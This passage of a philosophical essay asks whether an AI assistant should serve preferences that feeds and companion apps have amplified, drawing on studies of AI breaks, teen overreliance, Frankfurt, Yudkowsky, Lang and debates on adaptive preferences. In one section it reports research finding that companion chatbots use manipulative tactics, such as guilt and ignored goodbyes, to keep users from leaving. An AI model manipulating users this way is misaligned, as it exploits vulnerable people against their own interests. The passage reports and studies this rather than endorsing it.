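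Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, time spent socialising after one week accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. The effect was larger for people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day.

The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how lonely they said they were. More people finished in the group that gave up AI for two weeks (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), perhaps because they stood to earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. The researchers got similar estimates when they corrected for this difference in dropout. All the participants had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study excluded anyone who felt they couldn't do without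 it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a break from AI weakens the want for it. Two weeks afterwards, the longer-break group reported using AI less than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use wasn't significant. The bonus in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had a clearer after-effect on social media use.

This study covers assistants more than companions. Getting things done was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. If the result carries over to Mira, both her companion and her assistant may be reducing her contact with other people. The assistant could do so whenever it answers a question she would otherwise have asked a friend.

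### When users try to leave

In the trials, the researchers decided when the conversations ended, but commercial apps have a reason to prolong them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had an AI model play the user, and after the companion's fourth reply they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

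Because the users were simulated, this test shows what the apps do but not how people react. If the tactics work, though, a company that trains its chatbot to get another message from the user could make the chatbot clingy.

The people who struggle most to leave are hard to study in a trial, so researchers have turned to their online posts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started because they were lonely, stressed or lacking support from friends and parents. Yamashita's *週89時間利用も……* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study, mentions one user with 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Others lost sleep, let their schoolwork slip or gave up drawing and writing.

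These teenagers are in much the same position as the unwilling Mira. Some deleted the app, felt guilty about leaving the character, and reinstalled it when they next felt low. Others asked strangers on Reddit how to stop. They often tried to quit because they were embarrassed or feared they would never manage a relationship with a real person. Some managed to quit when they made new friends or found a partner, which suggests that the want had depended partly on what else was available to them. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

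Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Users felt guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Recognising a superstimulus may therefore help less with AI companions than with candy.

Posts like these can't show how common such experiences are, because people who use a companion happily for half an hour a day have little reason to ask a forum for help. Nobody checked the posters' ages, either. The posts also can't establish that the app caused the loneliness, since many of the teenagers said they started using it because they were lonely.

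### Addiction, attachment or neither?

Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that the 318 posts contained examples of all six components psychologists use to define behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and tolerance (needing more and more use to feel satisfied). PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers a similar study of 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. The researchers attribute much of the problem to how easily a chatbot gives people exactly what they ask for.

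But finding each component somewhere in a set of posts doesn't show that any one person has all six, let alone a disorder. A person who misses a companion, thinks about it often and turns to it when upset may be attached to it, as people are to friends, rather than addicted.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to tell addiction to a companion app from attachment to it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological or emotional dependence. Three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used addiction frameworks even though they were studying something closer to attachment. Several studies linked problematic use to loneliness and to seeing the AI as warm, trustworthy or sentient. They disagreed about the role of constant availability, one of the most obvious differences between a companion app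 and a friend.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar problem. Many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from scales for social media or smartphone use, and some may not distinguish emotional reliance on a chatbot from practical reliance. Someone who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline could score as dependent without feeling any affection for it.

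Researchers have much less data on chatbot conversations than on social media because the conversations are usually private (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). A team at Carnegie Mellon University is instead studying simulated conversations and court documents from cases of alleged harm. Court cases are likely to overrepresent the worst outcomes, and simulated users can't become attached to a chatbot.

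Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China and measured problematic dependence with six indicators: impaired control, distress, continued use, feeling understood, relying on the companion to manage emotions, and talking less to people offline. The unwilling Mira would score highly on impaired control, while the willing Mira might score highly on feeling understood. An assistant that saw only the total score could misread the willing Mira's fondness for the companion as a failure to control her use.

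## Can reflection settle which preferences count?

An assistant could ask Mira what she thinks of her own want instead of relying too heavily on a score or a log. Philosophers have tried two ways of giving her answer authority. One is to look for the desires she now endorses in herself, and the other is to work out what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Either would let the assistant set aside some of her wants without using its maker's opinion of how people should spend their evenings.

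### Wanting to want something

The best-known account of endorsement comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open the feed. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. To endorse a desire, a person must want it to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Someone can have a second-order desire without endorsing the desire it is about. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take it.

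He illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible physical addiction:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own will moved him.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving faded, he would try to revive it. He couldn't stop if he wanted to, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he has the will he wants.
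- The wanton has no view about which of his desires should win. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who acts on that craving. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults can act wantonly too.

Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, not how to measure welfare, but an assistant could borrow a test from him. It would serve a desire if the user wants that desire to move her. It would then help the unwilling Mira cut down on the feed, and help both the willing and the converted Mira free up their evenings for it. The test gives no answer on nights when Mira opens the feed without any view about her desire to do so. If the assistant asks her anyway, she may form a view only because it asked.

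### What an informed Mira would want

Idealising accounts, also called full-information accounts, add a requirement about how well a person thinks. Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want, which may differ from what that version would want for itself. A better-informed Mira with plenty of friends might have no use for a companion app but still advise the lonely Mira to keep hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar definition by Richard Arneson, which also requires a calm mood and no errors of reasoning, and notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what such preferences would be.

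For AI, the best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It would have a superintelligent AI act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for a system serving everybody rather than one person's assistant, but his examples concern individuals. In one, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had wanted.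 Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

He also names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't have one. Mira would be muddled if she deleted the app every Sunday and reinstalled it every Tuesday.

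Under an idealising account, the assistant should serve a desire if the user would still want it served after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over calmly. The unwilling Mira probably knows most of the facts already, and she favours cutting down when she is calm, so this test gives the same result as Frankfurt's.

The willing Mira's want could pass or fail. She may not know that the company trained her companion to get her to send another message, or that her friends have stopped inviting her out because she never comes. If she would still choose the four hours after learning this, her want passes. If she wouldn't, an assistant using Frankfurt's test would have failed to notice that her preference rested on ignorance.

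What Mira would want on reflection depends on whether she gets the facts before or after her conversion. Even with all the facts, she might have wanted to cut down last winter and might still defend her evenings today. She may differ from her earlier self less in what she knows than in how much she cares about quiet, company or books, and more information needn't remove that difference.

### Endorsement that exposure produced

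The willing user passes Frankfurt's test even if months on the app led her to endorse her desire. A chatbot can shift people's opinions of a technology, as one did when Velez and colleagues had it praise social media. If an amplifying system can strengthen both a desire and the user's approval of it, that approval can't independently confirm that the desire should count.

In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a similar case, in which someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both people may be fully responsible for the addict taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light may both be fully responsible for turning it on. By this reasoning, the feed's maker can't excuse itself by pointing out that Mira likes her evenings. But knowing who is responsible for a want doesn't settle whether a separate assistant should serve it.

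Frankfurt also allows people to form second-order volitions without seriously considering what is at stake. His test can therefore show that Mira has taken a side, but not that she took it for good reasons. Asking whether she endorses her endorsement wouldn't help much. Frankfurt argues that the series of endorsements can stop without being arbitrary once a person commits herself decisively, because she then sees no further question to ask. The converted Mira may be entirely decisive, and her companion's encouragement over the winter could have made her so.

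Frankfurt's defenders can reply that parents, friends and books have also shaped what Mira admires in herself, and that if influence alone disqualified an endorsement, nobody's would count. This is a good reason not to dismiss what the willing Mira says. But a defender who wants to treat the companion's influence differently from a friend's needs an argument about how a preference formed, which Frankfurt's test leaves out.

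### Comparing lives from one point of view

Better information may not correct for an app's influence. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anyone could be informed in the way full-information accounts require. To compare two lives, an idealised Mira would have to know what each is like for the person living it. Descriptions may not be enough, and living both lives may be impossible, because some experiences depend on not having had others. After a year of instant replies, Mira can't find out what a friend's slow letter is like for someone who has never known anything faster.

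In one suggested solution, the judge lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would leave anyone fit to compare the lives. Rosati argued that information changes the person who takes it in. The fully informed Mira might be so different that the actual Mira would have no reason to accept her advice.

These objections are strongest when the task is to rank whole lives. An assistant usually has to answer a smaller question, such as whether Mira would prefer a month of four-hour evenings or a month of one-hour evenings, and she can try both. She would still lack full information, and the order in which she tries them may affect her answer, but the answer would be her own and based on experience of both options.

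Yudkowsky adds that a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligent AI from this rule, but Mira's assistant has the same faults as a human helper, and its maker has something to sell. Under his rule, the assistant could remind the converted Mira of what she said last winter, but if she considered that and still disagreed, it couldn't overrule her and claim to be serving what she really wants.

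Yudkowsky would also require less certainty for a warning than for a positive recommendation. An assistant that is fairly sure Mira would regret paying for a year in advance could tell her so. It would need to be much more certain to tell her that her wiser self wants her to take up pottery.

### Is there a rational Mira underneath?

Idealising accounts are popular in behavioural economics, where researchers often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would prefer without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this procedure assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no good evidence that such an agent exists.

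In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they already owned it and were asked for a selling price, but at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference is hard to justify, but that doesn't make either price correct. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. This is a problem for anyone who trusts plans over impulses, because the workers were planning a week ahead and their choices still depended on the time of day. Mira's request on Sunday may likewise depend on whether she has just closed the app or just come back from a walk.

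Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. With unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, Joe would notice that position affects him, but he could not conclude from any principle of reasoning that fruit is better than cake. He may have no hidden preference between them for a cafeteria manager to discover. Treating the slow, reflective part of the mind as the rational agent does not solve this problem. That part probably evolved to support older, automatic processes, and may be unable to produce a complete set of preferences without them. If so, the reflective self in the model of moreish feeds is partly fictional.

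Infante and colleagues acknowledge limits to their critique. They accept that some mistakes are clear, as when people pay more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The unwilling Mira resembles that drug user. The critique is therefore a weaker objection to helping her than to an assistant's claim that it has found a hidden love of novels in the willing Mira.

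Daniel Hausman, a philosopher whose work Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, replied with the case of a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and always regrets it. He argues that observers needn't suppose a second agent lives inside her to say that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accepted that Hausman doesn't fully share the approach they had criticised, but his example didn't persuade them.

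*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's side of the argument by defining rationality as a fit between a person's attitudes, however she came to have them. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes changed just enough to fit together. The unwilling Mira intends to cut down, believes that clearing her evenings will stop her from doing so, and asks the assistant to clear them anyway. She could become consistent by dropping either the request or the intention, and it isn't obvious which is the smaller change.

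The willing Mira is already consistent, and so is the converted Mira, who gave up the aim that conflicted with her behaviour. If amplification caused her to give it up, the amplified want would fail a consistency test while she was resisting it and pass once she stopped.

### Reasoning with an AI adviser

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) discusses how an AI adviser should respond when its user's values seem to change. The adviser's purpose is to help people live by their own standards. It may help them make excuses if it accepts every change ("chasing the horizon"), but it may keep them from growing if it holds them to their original values ("dropping anchor").

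The adviser Lang describes keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. It builds both from what she says about herself and from data on her behaviour. Suppose it reminds Mira that she wanted to read more, and she replies, "That isn't me." Lang suggests that the models may be wrong, that her values may have changed, or that she may be disowning values she still holds because they are hard to live up to. If she says she never cared about reading, that suggests an error in the models, and if she says she no longer cares, that suggests her values have changed. But she could say either as an excuse while still holding the old values.

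Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and respond to the other's. The adviser can't veto a change, but it doesn't have to update its models just because the user tells it to. The user doesn't have to prove that her new values are good, only give some reason to believe that they have changed. Lang would ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If the user feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests a lapse, while feeling that her old aim now belongs to someone else suggests a real change. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

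This would improve on asking the converted Mira whether she is sure. She might say that she has made friends through the feed and now talks to them most nights, a discovery she and the assistant can discuss. Or she might say only that she stopped minding. Lang accepts that people can't always explain a real change, so the second answer wouldn't prove anything was wrong.

But Lang's three explanations don't single out a real change of values caused by another company's optimisation. The converted Mira may feel quite detached from last winter's resolution, and the adviser would take that as a sign of real change. Requiring stronger proof for sudden changes would also miss a want that had grown by a few minutes a week.

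A thought experiment by Warren Quinn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how small steps can add up to a large harm. A man has an implanted device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up by one, and he can never turn it down. He accepts each time because no single step makes a noticeable difference to his pain, but eventually he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. An adviser that compared his condition only with the week before would never find a reason to object. It would have to compare his condition with what it was on a fixed earlier date and consider the whole change. Unlike the converted Mira, Quinn's man comes to regret the result.

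The adviser may also change the values it is trying to identify, which Lang calls the interference problem. People often give machines more authority than they deserve. If the assistant tells Mira that she is really a sociable person, she may believe it and act on it until it becomes true. Lang thinks the risk is greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, are easily influenced and have few other people to offset its influence. An assistant would therefore most influence users as isolated as the lonelier versions of Mira. Lang suggests that, by default, an adviser should stick to facts and present them in the least biasing way it can. Lang also points out that advertisers already influence people without their consent.

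The wording of even a neutral question can affect the answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) cites research showing that people choose differently when asked which option to reject instead of which to accept. "Which evenings do you want to keep for the app?" and "Which evenings do you want back?" might therefore produce different calendars. With millions of users, one company's choice of wording could shift how a whole population spends its time. Koralus wants AI systems to ask open, Socratic questions instead of steering people towards answers chosen in advance. He also warns against exaggerating the problem, because large framing effects are hard to find and some weaken with experience. Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be free of values, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

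### Repairs that researchers could test

The most obvious way to weaken the app's influence on Mira's judgement is to have her reflect after a period without it. Breaks can have lasting effects, but the Douyin experiment suggests that the kind of break matters. Turning off personalisation reduced people's later use more than stopping altogether did. So there may be no single answer to what Mira would want without the app. Timing may matter too, because early in a break she may miss the app badly, and later she may forget what she got from it.

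Researchers could randomly assign users to breaks of one, four or twelve weeks, and ask them before the break, at the end of it and a month after they resume how much they want to use the app. If the answers stabilised as breaks got longer, and people still agreed with them after resuming, that would be good evidence that a break improves judgement. If people changed their minds by the end of the break and changed back once they resumed, researchers would have found two stable opinions and no reason yet to prefer one. The experiment would also need a comparison group taking a break from something like choir practice, because time away might reduce people's interest in any activity, and wanting the app less would then not be evidence against it.

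Another repair is to have the person reflect from several starting points and trust the conclusions that keep recurring. Yudkowsky raises a version of this for his own proposal, noting that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to much the same result, or each to a different one. An assistant could ask Mira the same question on different days, in different moods and with opposite wordings. Researchers could easily test this approach by randomising the conditions and measuring how often the same person reaches the same answer. A low rate would support the doubts of Infante and colleagues.

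A high rate would not show whether the app had changed Mira's answers. Suppose each answer equals t + b + e, where t is the preference the assistant is looking for, b is the effect of months on the app, and e is the effect of that day's mood and wording. If the assistant averages enough answers, e will tend to cancel out, leaving t + b. To estimate b, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to start using the app later, which would give them an average effect for a group. For Mira herself, the assistant would have little to go on except what she said before she installed the app.

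The remaining fix is to use Mira's preferences about how her preferences may change. Yudkowsky includes these in his definition, so that an extrapolation counts only the desires the person would want counted. Lang gives the example of someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not in a month and not by whatever means it takes. Mira might say in advance that she is happy for friends, films and arguments to change her mind. She might add that if she comes to like the app more just by using it more, she wants the assistant to raise this with her before acting on the new preference.

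If Mira can repeal such a rule whenever she likes, the app may wear down her commitment to it along with her other objections. If she can't, she is bound by a choice she made when she had less experience. Similarly, Lang points out that if a user could persuade the adviser to replace its method for judging changes, the adviser would give up the standard it had used to approve the replacement.

To find out how stable these rules are, researchers could ask people to write their own before installing a companion app, randomly assign half of them to wait three months before installing it, and then ask everyone whether they would keep their rules. If those who had used the app relaxed their rules more than those who had waited, using it would have changed their standards as well as their wants. The experiment couldn't show whether the original or the relaxed standards have more authority, because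 the users might have learned that their worries were unfounded.

If the converted Mira had written such a rule last winter, the assistant could use her own instructions as grounds to question her new opinion. The willing Mira never wrote one, so if the assistant applied the rule to her, it would be imposing its maker's view of which changes are suspect.

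## Does the origin of a preference matter?

Most philosophical work on suspect preferences concerns people who have learned to want less. The standard example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox to criticize utilitarian theories that judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

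Elster calls a preference that people have adjusted to their options in this way an adaptive preference. He objects that it is circular to defend an arrangement by citing a preference the arrangement itself produced. The makers of Mira's feed would be making the same circular argument if they defended its design by pointing out how much she wants it. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers commonly justify recommender systems as ways of satisfying users' preferences, without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

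Mira's assistant has to decide whether to clear her evenings, though, rather than defend the feed. Elster's argument doesn't settle that decision, because a fox who now finds grapes disgusting wouldn't gain much from being fed them.

### Changes behind a person's back

Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. Someone may know that an option is closed and deliberately try to enjoy what remains, which he calls character planning. Mira would be doing this if she moved to a town without a cinema and tried to learn to like hill walking. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his noticing. Elster adds that this kind of change tends to go too far, and that it usually lowers someone's opinion of what is out of reach, while people who plan their characters usually raise their opinion of what they can get.

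In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) asks why it should matter that a change in preference is unconscious. People rarely cultivate hunger or a wish to sleep deliberately, and those desires don't threaten anybody's autonomy. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself only if she would endorse her values on reflection and her reflection is free of covert influence. He calls an influence covert if it could explain her preference only as long as she didn't know about it.

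Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. Viewers come to want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. A viewer who found out about the frames might still want ice cream for reasons of her own, or might have a craving that she disowns. In neither case would the hidden frames explain a preference she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knows that he believes it only because he can't reach them. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) extends this test to well-being by arguing that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation.

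Part of Mira's want may fail Colburn's test. If she is fond of her companion because she thinks it misses her, she won't stay fond of it for that reason once she learns that its maker trained it to get replies. But much of the companion's appeal doesn't depend on concealment. A quick, warm reply can still attract her when she knows why it is quick and warm, and some companion users felt grief and guilt even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Colburn's test would allow that kind of influence.

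In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that even a covert origin doesn't show that a preference is defective. The cause of a preference is separate from any justification for it, and something other than the original cause may sustain it. The viewer may keep wanting ice cream because it is good. Bruckner notes that Colburn seems sympathetic to a further condition, that a covertly formed preference is defective only if the person would reject it on learning how she got it. An assistant could apply this condition by telling Mira how the feed and the companion work and asking whether she still wants her evenings clear. Bruckner would have her consider both the preference and the process that formed it.

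### What a preference does to a life

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what people's preferences lead them to accept. She never defines adaptive preferences, so *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) reconstructs her view from her examples. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to a limit and is better off for it. Women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh, India, had no electricity, teachers or buses, and didn't think this was bad because they had never known anything else. Since both the child and the women have adapted, Nussbaum needs something else to tell the cases apart. She uses a list of central capabilities, the opportunities she thinks every person is entitled to, such as forming attachments, playing and planning one's own life.

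Nussbaum also describes women who felt no anger about their living conditions until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. They then demanded clean water and a health visitor. Outsiders had set out to create that discontent, and she approves of the result, so she can't be objecting to deliberate influence as such.

In *Adaptive Preferences*, Serene Khader judges a preference by both its effects and its history. She treats a preference as suspect if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She also warns that an observer may mistake another culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad options, for a damaged preference. She recommends starting from the assumption that people generally want to flourish.

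Neither philosopher would condemn the willing Mira's evenings of videos just because an app had amplified her want for them. Nussbaum's list guarantees opportunities that people may decline to use, and watching videos is a form of play. Their accounts apply more clearly to the teenagers who lost sleep and let their schoolwork slip.

Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's approach still fails to respect some people. It lets them live by their own convictions but doesn't recognise the value of their preferences that conflict with the list. An assistant whose maker had listed companionship as a basic good could do everything a solitary Mira asked and still treat her solitude as a defect.

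### Is adaptation itself a fault?

Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth satisfying. Someone who stops longing for a job she will never get, and comes to value the one she has, may be better off for it. He would let her judge, on reflection, whether she is. Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. On his view, the fact that a preference is adaptive doesn't matter in itself, and anything wrong with the preference has another explanation.

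*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences contain an error in reasoning. Suppose a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, then finds she can't get the efficient car. She has a reason to buy the elegant one instead, but her commute is as long as ever, so she has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less.

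Mira could make this mistake when explaining her winter. If she says her friends were never much fun, when all that has changed is that she sees them less, she is reasoning like the fox. If she says they are as good company as ever but she would rather be at home, she isn't. An assistant might notice the difference in conversation, but it would sometimes be wrong, because people also discover that their friends bore them.

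### When the cause is an extra option

The fox and the women in Andhra Pradesh had too few options, whereas Mira gained one. Suppose she used to spend her evenings with friends, at choir practice or reading. If the choir had closed and she had then decided that singing was dull, she would be in the fox's position. Instead, she can still do all three, but she also has an app that she came to prefer. In simple models of choice, an extra option can't make a person worse off, because she can always ignore it.

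Critics of adaptive preferences also worry that people will settle for less than they are owed. Nobody is denying Mira anything, so her contentment can't be used to excuse a deprivation.

The two cases become more alike if Mira loses her alternatives to the app. After a winter of refusals, her friends may stop inviting her out, and the choir may give her place to someone else. By spring her books may be the only alternative left, and she may tell herself that she never liked singing. Her preferences can then adapt to her reduced options in the ordinary way. Elster's circle also returns, since the company could cite her lack of interest in going out as proof that she has lost nothing by using the app.

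There is little evidence on how often this happens, although people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks met others in person more. Mira's friends may also be staying in with their own feeds. If so, she has fewer options whatever she does with her own feed, much as the students who wanted everyone to quit TikTok couldn't achieve that by quitting alone.

The older debate therefore applies to some users because of displacement, and an assistant with calendar access could identify some of them. If Mira had dinner with friends most weeks last year and hasn't done so since January, the assistant has a reason to ask what happened. But if she still sees her friends every weekend and just wants the app more than she used to, she has lost nothing that her preferences could have adapted to, and an objection to her want has to rest on the fact that a company helped create it.

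### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued about manufactured wants long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. He has every reason to look for goods that satisfy the craving. But if he had raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

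Galbraith thought that rich countries were in the second situation. In his account, companies create wants through advertising, and people want what they see their neighbours buy. Economists then defend more production by saying that it satisfies those wants. He compared them to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He also inferred that wants which advertisers can create aren't urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

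Like Elster, Galbraith was attacking a justification. He accepted that a society might have good reason to satisfy wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, and objected only when the process of satisfying wants also created them. Mira's companion fits this description closely, because her conversations with it can supply data for training a more attractive version. If the assistant renewed her subscription, it would help pay for the next round of amplification.

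Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025) reprints Friedrich Hayek's 1961 reply to Galbraith. Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from a society that already supplies the goods, with food, shelter and sex probably the only exceptions. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make a taste for Jane Austen worthless, since nobody wanted novels before someone had written one, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, sometimes employing writers to do it.

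Galbraith's inference about urgency looks mistaken. Advertising also helped to sell washing machines, which saved people a great deal of drudgery. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, starts from a premise close to Hayek's, that people construct their preferences partly through their dealings with technology. If that is right, an assistant that served only wants "original with" Mira, in Galbraith's phrase, would have very few wants to serve.

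Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He didn't believe any producer could, because each is only one of many influences and competes with the others. Even if every consumer faced pressure from a single producer, he expected the example of other people to offset it.

A company that ranks a feed has advantages that advertisers in 1961 lacked. It can test its product on Mira every night and adjust it to her responses. It also partly chooses which other people's example she sees, which weakens the influence that Hayek relied on to protect her. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, points out that recommendations from parents, friends and guidebooks have always helped shape who people become. Such advice is most useful to people who understand why they are getting it, and an opaque feed can lead them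 to false conclusions about themselves. If Mira's feed keeps showing her videos about the joys of living alone, she may conclude that she is a solitary person, when the ranking reflects only that she watches such videos to the end. Brown also sees a benefit in unexpected recommendations, which can prompt people to question who they think they are.

Even so, the measured effects of warm chatbots and ranked feeds are far too small to determine what people want, so Hayek's condition isn't met for the average user. It may be closer to being met for the heaviest users, whom averages describe badly.

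### Why not every cultivated taste?

Hayek's point about novels leads to a challenge for anyone who would discount Mira's want because of its history:

1. The makers of the app largely caused Mira to want her evenings with it.
2. If other people's influence largely explains a want, an assistant has less reason to serve it.
3. So the assistant has less reason to serve Mira's want.
4. Other people's influence also largely explains tastes for novels, choral music and good wine.
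5. So the assistant has less reason to serve those tastes too.

Hardly anyone would accept the last step, and the fourth is hard to deny. The first is an empirical claim that may be false of a particular user, who might have loved short videos from the first one she saw. If it is true of Mira, her critic has to give up the second premise or restrict it to certain kinds of influence, which must include the app's but not the novels'.

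Intent doesn't separate the influences that make a want suspect from those that don't. The app's makers meant to increase Mira's use, but literature teachers also mean to change what their pupils want. A recommender can also shift its users' preferences when nobody intended it to, as one did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. The makers' incentives may be more informative, because a company that earns money from Mira's hours on the app does so whether or not those hours do her any good. That is a reason to look more closely at the want, but it doesn't show that the want is bad, since publishers also profit from books that people buy and never finish.

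Whether an influence depends on concealment is a better test. A teacher can tell the class what she is trying to do and still succeed. Crisp contrasts this with an invented cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, which sells by appealing to customers' unconscious desire for adventure. If its advertisements openly told adventurous people to buy the brand, the appeal would be laughable and stop working. Similarly, a companion might lose some of its influence over Mira if it explained, each time she said goodbye, that it was trying to keep her online. But an endless supply of good videos amplifies the desire to watch without concealing anything, so a rule against concealment would still allow much of the amplification.

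Most pleasures begin without reasons. People love songs before they can say why, and children like sugar without being persuaded to. A critic could instead object that the app, unlike persuasion, bypasses Mira's reasons, but if that makes her want defective, then most pleasures are defective too.

What happens to a want afterwards may matter more than its origin. A taste for novels usually fades if the novels stop being enjoyable. In addiction, wanting can outlast liking, and some of Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder at parting from their chatbot while liking it less. If a want outlasts the person's own reasons for it, something has gone wrong that doesn't usually go wrong with cultivated tastes. But a woman's love for a difficult brother may outlast every reason she could give, and few people would call that a defect. The criterion works best for things that people value only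 because they enjoy them. The willing Mira may value her feed only for that reason but regard her companion more like a brother.

Resistance to revision is the most useful of these criteria for an assistant, because it can show up in Mira's present behaviour. For the same reason, it is hardly a criterion of origin. If it is the right criterion, Dorsey is mostly correct, because a want's history helps an observer guess whether the person would revise it when given new reasons, but the fault is the want's present resistance to revision.

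### Debunking a want

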